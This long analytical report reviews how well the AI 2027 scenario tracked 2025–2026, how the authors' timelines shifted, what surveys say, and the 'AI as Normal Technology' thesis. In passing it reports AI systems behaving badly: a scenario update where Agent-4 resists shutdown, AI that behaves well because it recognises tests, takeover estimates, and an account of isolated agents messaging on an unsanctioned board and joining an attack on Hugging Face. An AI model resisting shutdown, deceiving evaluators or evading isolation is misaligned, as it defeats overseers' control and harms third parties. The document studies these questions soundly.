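| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading companies are worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| 80% time horizon follows the timeline model | 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times, depending on the curve |
| AI's contribution to research speed | Behind |
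| Growth in computing power | Mostly on pace, perhaps except for the largest training run |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary figure was 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, consumer agents that could book a trip appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users, as predicted.

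If the events in the scenario's 2027 unfold at 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would take place between roughly August 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their own estimate later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

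Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, which gave them many chances to be generous. For example, progress on time horizons was only 0.66 times as fast as predicted when measured against the graph originally published with the scenario, which contained an error, but it was on schedule when measured against a central run of the model. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first and got 58 to 66%. A plain average of the individual predictions would have given 75%, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering number.

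The result for research speed is the hardest to interpret. After METR's trial found that AI had slowed experienced developers down, the AI Futures Project decided that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about equal to its original estimate for the start of the year. The low score therefore mostly reflects a corrected starting point, and AI's contribution may still have grown quickly during the year.

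*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check in autumn 2025, found the world about one month behind the story. Covering five months of the story in six months is a pace of about 83%, slightly better than the *AI 2027* team's own grade. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research, though respondents, like the *AI 2027* team, were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Because other forecasters also predicted 2025 reasonably well, the scenario's accuracy for that year is weak evidence about the claims that set it apart, such as the theft, the scheming AI and the explosion in research.

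### The scenario against 2026

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In AI 2027, AI doubles and then triples the pace of algorithmic progress around January 2027. The scenario attributes half of all AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress becomes 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's judgements about Anthropic in autumn 2026 imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, with a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.1. On this measure, Anthropic was close to the scenario's schedule.

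Time horizons look further behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected that progress at the scenario's speed would bring an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached about four hours in the spring. Reaching 120 hours would take nearly five more doublings, or until about the end of 2027 at four months per doubling. Meeting the original schedule would have required a doubling roughly every two months, though unreleased models may have narrowed the gap.

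The politics have diverged more from the scenario. In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, is well ahead of the rest, and only its weaker rivals ask the government for a slowdown. By early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, and that September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) updates the story so that Agent-4 resists when the company tries to shut it down, and OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind. Even a two-month pause for safety would therefore put OpenBrain behind both rivals unless they paused too.

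## Surveys and revised forecasts: how expected dates moved and what followed

In the year and a half after publishing *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later, then moved them to earlier dates than their original ones. Some people took the shift to later dates as proof that short timelines had been a false alarm. After the forecasts moved earlier, several prominent researchers called for an immediate slowdown.

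### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. It moved later again during 2025, and other forecasters also grew more cautious. After GPT-5 came out that August, Greenblatt extrapolated METR's time horizons and estimated that AI was about four years away from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability.

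The largest change came at the end of December with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*. On its default settings, an automated coder would arrive in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?"). The default settings were Lifland's, as the project pointed out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but several newspapers presented dates like these as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own estimate was "around 2030", according to an X post quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

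FutureSearch, whose staff had forecast alongside the *AI 2027* team, describes Kokotajlo and Lifland as drifting towards its later, more conservative dates during 2025 and then "snapping back" to earlier ones in early 2026.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone and median | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder: mid-2032 | AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding; allowance for model errors and data shortages |
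| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder: from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Time horizons doubling faster; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder: from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Time horizons doubling faster |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder: November 2027 | Two new methods agreed with the old one; events at about 75% of *AI 2027*'s pace |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder: January 2030 | New methods, with a smaller allowance for model errors |
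| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder: January 2029 | First published forecast |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The milestone in the last row is harder than the others, because a superhuman AI researcher also replaces the people who decide which experiments to run. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that such a researcher would arrive before 2029, so his date for the same milestone moved by about a year. Lifland's moved by more than two years, since in August he had not expected even the easier milestone until 2030.

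Lifland and colleagues also changed what their forecasts assume. Until August, they had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some had assumed the opposite of what their documentation implied. Since then, all their dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates AI research in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The third is a possible intelligence explosion. In some simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until companies have more computing power.

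To estimate when the first stage will arrive, the forecasters need to know how capable an AI must be to replace all of a company's programmers. They first measured this capability by METR's time horizon. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

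In August they added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a guess at what such a company would earn once it had an automated coder. That revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate.

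Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after a correction, the date would be November 2027. If the current speedup were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date would be spring 2030. The full model, which also lets AI speed up its own development, gave earlier dates than this simple version.

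Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he chose the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues say that they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### Why METR's result was such a surprise

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied AI had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of an acceleration that large by then was less than 4%.

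A rough calculation shows why making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from software and half from growing computing power, and that labour and computing power count equally in software research. If AI makes researchers 1.7 times as productive, software progress becomes 1.3 times as fast (the square root of 1.7) and overall progress 1.15 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would take nearly six times as much labour. The AI Futures Model is more elaborate, but it also assumes that a limited supply of chips for experiments reduces the benefit of extra labour. In August its inputs included a doubling of programmers' speed and a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI made research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive.

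Either AI was helping far more than the forecasters had thought, labour matters more than it does in their model, or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. Their forecast timeline had lengthened in December largely because they lowered the speed-up they assumed AI would provide before full automation. If METR's estimate is right, lowering that assumption was a mistake.

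They then tried several other ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
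| Keeping only the simulations that match METR's acceleration | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but they share some of their evidence. Several rely on data from Anthropic, and more than one uses staff estimates. The February date is the least trustworthy. Few of the model's simulated futures contained an acceleration as large as METR's, so the date comes from unusual simulations by a model that had just made a large error. The forecasters also treated 1.7 as exact, although they derived it from METR's estimate of the overall acceleration, which ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026, the filtered model gave later dates.

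*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, presents a variant of the AI Futures Model that shows how much the forecast depends on research taste. The variant splits taste into two parts. The first is judging whether an improvement found in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which an AI can practise because the answer comes back quickly. The second is judging whether a better test score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. In the original model, taste improves by three standard deviations (a measure of how widely human researchers differ) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The variant keeps that rate for the first part and lowers it to half a standard deviation for the second. This moves the forecast date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything from June 2027 to February 2029.

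The lower rate is an assumption. It has some support, because when models designed AI evaluations for METR, the evaluations were useless. Against it, Brendan Halstead, one of the August forecasters, cites preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste. But those tasks had verifiable answers, so the results provide little evidence about the part of taste that is hard to check.

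### What surveys say, and what they ask

Wider groups of forecasters have given much later dates, and a lot of the difference comes from how the question was worded. The largest survey below was run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts and is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the institute's panel. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

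| Source | Milestone | Sample and date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2,778 published AI researchers in the whole survey, October 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Same survey | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
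| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a set of tests including a Turing test and a video game | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system": harder tests, including assembling a model car | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |

The answers to the two AI Impacts questions are 69 years apart, even though the questions sound almost equivalent, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The AI Futures Project notes that answers also depended heavily on whether respondents were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year at which it became probable. It suspects, probably rightly, that most experts haven't thought much about the question. If so, neither 2047 nor 2116 deserves much weight as an estimate, though the survey is decent evidence that AI researchers had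 no settled view.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. A conditional median of 2050 therefore implies, very roughly, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. All of these samples predate METR's report, and AI Impacts collected its answers before the first reasoning models.

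The gap between the two Metaculus dates partly reflects robotics, since the question with the later date requires a system that can assemble a model car. That requirement matters for forecasting factory jobs, but a planner worried about AI automating research can ignore it.

AI companies have used another definition. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research tried to make that prediction precise enough to test. It argued that the prediction would probably fail, but gave Anthropic some credit for making one and wished the company had also predicted what would happen before then.

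Such intermediate predictions would help, but they wouldn't resolve every disagreement about timelines. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks. Still, two people could agree about every benchmark and disagree about the date if one of them thinks high scores leave most of the real work undone.

### Reactions to the later dates

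Some officials had dismissed short timelines before the December model appeared. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were converging in performance, whereas the pessimists had expected one of them to improve itself and move far ahead of the rest. This was a fair criticism of *AI 2027*, in which one company is well ahead, but it isn't evidence of when AI will automate research, because several companies could reach that point at about the same time.

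In January 2026, the reported delay seemed to many people to confirm that progress was slower than enthusiasts had claimed. Malcolm Murray, who worked on the International AI Safety Report, said many people had pushed back their dates as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, he said AI would need far more practical skills for something like *AI 2027* to happen. He also expected enormous inertia in the real world to delay complete social change. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, said that having a superintelligent computer for military work would not mean you could fit it into strategy documents built up over 20 years. The last two remarks appeared in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) ("The AI expert who made a grim prediction").

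Inertia in armies and ministries is a good reason to expect slow social change, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools quickly and need no outside permission to use them for research. Murray's point about practical skills is more relevant to progress inside these companies.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models don't learn on the job. A new employee becomes useful over months by picking up context and correcting her own mistakes, while a model starts each session afresh, however clever it is. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does by 2032. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had run Tesla's self-driving research, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that models lacked continual learning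 and much else. His work on self-driving cars had taught him how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a reliable product.

Kokotajlo took part of this argument seriously. In December he named continual learning and data efficiency as the two supposed limits of current AI that he found especially plausible, after a decade in which AI had overcome one such limit after another. METR's report also weakens the argument less than one might expect. AI could speed up research at Anthropic without learning on the job, because engineers there can supply the context and check the results. Such a speedup wouldn't show that AI can do the research without them.

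By November 2026 Patel had also revised his forecast. He predicted that by 2030 AI would at least match the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. This date was only two years earlier than the one in his previous forecast, but the new milestone is considerably harder to reach.

### The calls for urgency in November 2026

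The day after METR's report came out, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Four days later, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

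Paul Christiano's warning drew particular attention. He helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He had been a leading proponent of the view that AI would take off gradually. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. By 19 November the defence press was covering the new dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that superintelligent AI might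 arrive as soon as the following year.

Many of these warnings respond to the same METR report, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Readers of the report also could not see most of its strongest evidence. Mowshowitz thought that many people were now overreacting after underreacting before. He argued that the companies had been describing their internal progress for months, so a report confirming it should have surprised nobody. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Naam drew the opposite lesson from company data, and thought it was time to rely on AI's record in real work instead of extrapolating from benchmarks.

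### Does changing the date discredit the forecaster?

In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expected critics to treat an uneventful 2027 as the end of the forecasters' credibility. He compared the forecasters to Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose a little credibility, but not much. Likewise, events should come later than a good forecaster's median date half the time.

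That is right, but a forecaster could use the same defence after any miss. One way to tell good revisions from bad ones is to check whether outsiders can predict the next one. If someone's date slips by a year every year, the forecaster should already have allowed for the next slip. In 2025 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved later, and in 2026 they moved earlier three times in a row. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only slight evidence that the two were reacting too slowly.

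Revisions can also be judged by whether new facts caused them. The April and November revisions followed new measurements. The December one came mainly from rebuilding the model, which the AI Futures Project acknowledged had shifted its views more than any new evidence. That revision shows that the earlier model was a poor guide, and the November surprise suggests that its replacement had a serious flaw too. The model's exact dates therefore deserve little weight, though the forecasts are still worth reading because the forecasters publish their assumptions and misses.

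The forecasts apply only if there is no "substantial" slowdown. If companies slow down in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the forecasts will have been neither right nor wrong. Critics could fairly ask the forecasters to say in advance how much of a slowdown would count as substantial.

A two-year shift in a forecast should change a plan only if it affects the part of the forecast the plan relies on. In December 2025, Lifland thought there was a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027. He gave the same estimate in August 2026, although his median had moved from mid-2032 to January 2030. Someone preparing for an early arrival had no reason to relax when newspapers reported a delay, and little reason to hurry when the median moved earlier in August.

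The November revision was different because it moved the early part of the distribution. Lifland now thought a harder milestone would likely arrive in 2027. On his August median, a company that needed two years to protect its model weights against foreign spies could start at once and finish before AI had automated its coding. On his November forecast, it would probably finish too late, so it would need either more time or a cruder defence that could be ready within months.

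## The history of technology adoption: AI as a normal technology

The date when AI automates research matters most to a planner if large effects soon follow. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect those effects to take decades, however fast the models improve. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out.

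Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan told the writer Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he expects AI to transform mental work much as machines once transformed physical work. The thesis is partly a prediction and partly advice. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough.

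### Four stages with separate speeds

Their argument adapts an older theory of how innovations spread. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns the methods into products. Then individuals and firms decide whether to use the products, and finally whole industries, laws and customs adapt. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, gives each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

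| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps people | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

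Benchmarks therefore measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers spend their time on other tasks, such as drafting legal filings, and there is no single correct way to draft one.

The gap between capability and reliability delays the second stage. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 99% of the time. It completes the whole task only 82% of the time, and to reach 99% it would have to cut its error rate per step from 1% to 0.05%. A chess program can remove its errors by playing itself millions of times, and DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed every human player after a few hours of self-play. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But safety limited how far the companies could expand each round, and the process took more than two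 decades.

A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan, Kapoor and others had earlier listed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as predicting who is likely to commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

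The main example of slow adaptation in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electric factory, taken from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Steam-powered factories had been built around a central power plant, and early attempts to electrify them brought little advantage, as co-author Arvind Narayanan explained in an interview with O'Reilly. The gains came when owners redesigned the whole building around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. By this analogy, a firm that gives its staff chatbots but keeps every meeting and approval step has adopted the new technology without reorganizing its work to benefit from it.

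The analogy with electricity has limits. Electrification required wires and motors in every building, while a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of users overnight. In a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that instant access had probably made diffusion slightly faster. Unlike electricity, AI may also help a firm plan its own reorganisation, though the firm's managers would still have to agree to it.

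### Intelligence, power and ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor think that "superintelligence" is a confused idea and that the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge give them far more power. On this view, an AI that is brilliant at chemistry is dangerous only if somebody lets it order the chemicals. People who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that very capable AI will gain power, so they try to give it good goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

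"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that few real tasks will resemble chess, at which computers far outperform people. In particular, it predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction is hard to refute because the people in this comparison are allowed to use AI tools themselves. A forecaster who just copies the AI's answer would tie with it despite contributing nothing.

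The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that charity was a poor test, because people often give willingly. That objection is fair, but the result still makes it less likely that people are already close to the limit of persuasion.

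Narayanan and Kapoor want to control AI with methods borrowed from engineering and computer security. For example, a company whose AI agent pays its suppliers could let the agent read invoices but not add new bank accounts, cap each payment, halt everything if the day's total looks unusual, and have an auditor check a sample each month. None of these controls depends on the agent being honest. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon start approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

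Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that an AI would have to prove itself on smaller jobs long before anyone gave it control over something important, and that a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry would not be given more responsibility. This is a good argument about AIs that take instructions too literally, but a much weaker one about an AI that behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside the system and use other AIs to catch it.

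The AI as Normal Technology guide claims that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That became difficult to believe in the summer of 2026. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Isolation is the kind of ordinary control the thesis relies on. One failure doesn't prove that such controls can't work, but this one happened at a company with plenty of money and expertise.

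### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy of resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences against AI-written fraud outside the model, in spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would guard against biological weapons by screening orders for dangerous materials. These defences also work against criminals who don't use AI.

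Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as requiring licences to build powerful models or banning the public release of model weights. They argue that enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive, because the techniques are widely known and training gets cheaper every year. If everyone depended on a few models, one flaw would affect every product built on them, as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Society would also be badly unprepared if the weights leaked anyway. These objections apply especially strongly to a single government AGI project, which would be the most extreme form of this concentration. Narayanan argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate both corporate and government power, and he is more worried about unchecked capitalism.

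They also object on principle, arguing that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They regard published probabilities of an AI catastrophe as personal judgements, based on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model.

The journalist Derek Thompson called Kapoor and Narayanan's essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he had seen about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He accepted their view of the job market but thought that AI had dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't foresee, and that these justified "extraordinary" action by governments, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* (2026) that three features make an intervention extraordinary: it acts on harm that hasn't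 happened yet, it restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. They argued that an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

"AI as Normal Technology" also compares AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to get. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent, since rivals can match the leading models within months. It considers export controls on chips a modest measure, though a weak way to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

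However, advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for anyone trying to train the best model this year. Restricting access to them might therefore delay the spread of an ability without preventing it, and how much the delay helps depends on how defenders use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this reasoning for voluntary government tests before a model's release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

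The open release of model weights is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's policy. They concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that open release would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a change of course would affect only later models.

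### How fast people and firms are adopting AI

In August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American adults and found that 40% used generative AI. Most of these users used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The economists estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults in their first three years, but they cost far more than a chatbot, and the comparison does not account for how many hours people spent using either.

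The share of US businesses that say they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures from a regular Census Bureau survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five more years to reach 50%, though growth might well speed up, as it often does in the middle of a technology's spread. Because the survey question is yes-or-no, a firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI.

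McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year before. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the history of electrification, in which companies spent first and saw gains after they reorganised. We would also see this if many of the agents didn't work very well, or if competition led companies to pass the savings on to customers.

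Software is the best place to look for a quick effect from AI, because programmers adopted it early and their product needs no factory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may have improved existing products without adding to the number of releases. Still, a forecast that used the growth in code to measure economic impact would be far too high.

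### Where slow diffusion may not help

An AI company can use a new model for its own research without persuading a customer, a regulator or a hospital board. This is the most serious problem for the normal-technology thesis, and METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed made it more pressing. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the AI as Normal Technology guide that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, where it can't remove them by redesigning itself. If AI cut the discovery of a drug from four years to one month but trials still took six years, patients would get the drug after about six years instead of ten. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improvement would make this more likely.

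The answer works for medicine and much of the economy, but some effects of AI don't depend on diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without slow organisational adoption, so their case on misuse depends on defenders keeping up. Their original essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. Much of *AI 2027* is about cyberattacks, stolen models and armed forces. A reader can therefore accept all of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims about factories and hospitals and still worry about what happens between governments.

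Another objection is that people took up coding agents very quickly, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's code shows. *At a glance*, an index of Narayanan and Kapoor's writing, lists their June 2026 response, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They argue more generally that having access to a technology isn't the same as using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. But by their account, use then rose dramatically because GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users didn't have to learn anything, so better product design can sometimes remove an obstacle that looked like human habit.

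Competition might also push companies to deploy AI before it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are old, and that regulation has ended them in industries from steamboats to aviation by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. They concede that social media was an exception, because its harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow. Unreleased models used inside AI companies seem closer to social media, since outsiders may not even know which model did what.

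On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now say they take self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep growing quickly, but they still expect the pace of change to depend more on organisations than on capabilities. They criticise many AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, and think some of the industry's harshest critics assume the same. They also criticise people who point out the bottlenecks without asking how to ease them. If clinical trials delay a cure, for example, they want to know how to make trials faster.

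Their evidence against imminent self-improvement is the trial in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. The trial was part of their own evaluation project, so the result would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the argument replicated it.

### What both sides agreed on in 2025

In July 2025, some of the people on each side spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out the views Kapoor and Narayanan shared with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team. Much of this common ground depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

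"Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 essay written jointly by people from both sides of the debate, expects AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. If AI automated one part of AI research, other parts would still hold it back, so overall progress would speed up but not dramatically. People whose tasks AI took over could probably switch to others. The essay also says that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, nothing about it would be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI could be built in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world.

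| Joint expectation | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, perhaps even the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | Close, and early |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Too soon to tell |
| Before strong AGI, AI won't work alone for long periods | Doubtful |
| In early 2029, AI won't be able to discover new science independently | Doubtful in mathematics |
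| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | The *AI 2027* side is no longer confident |

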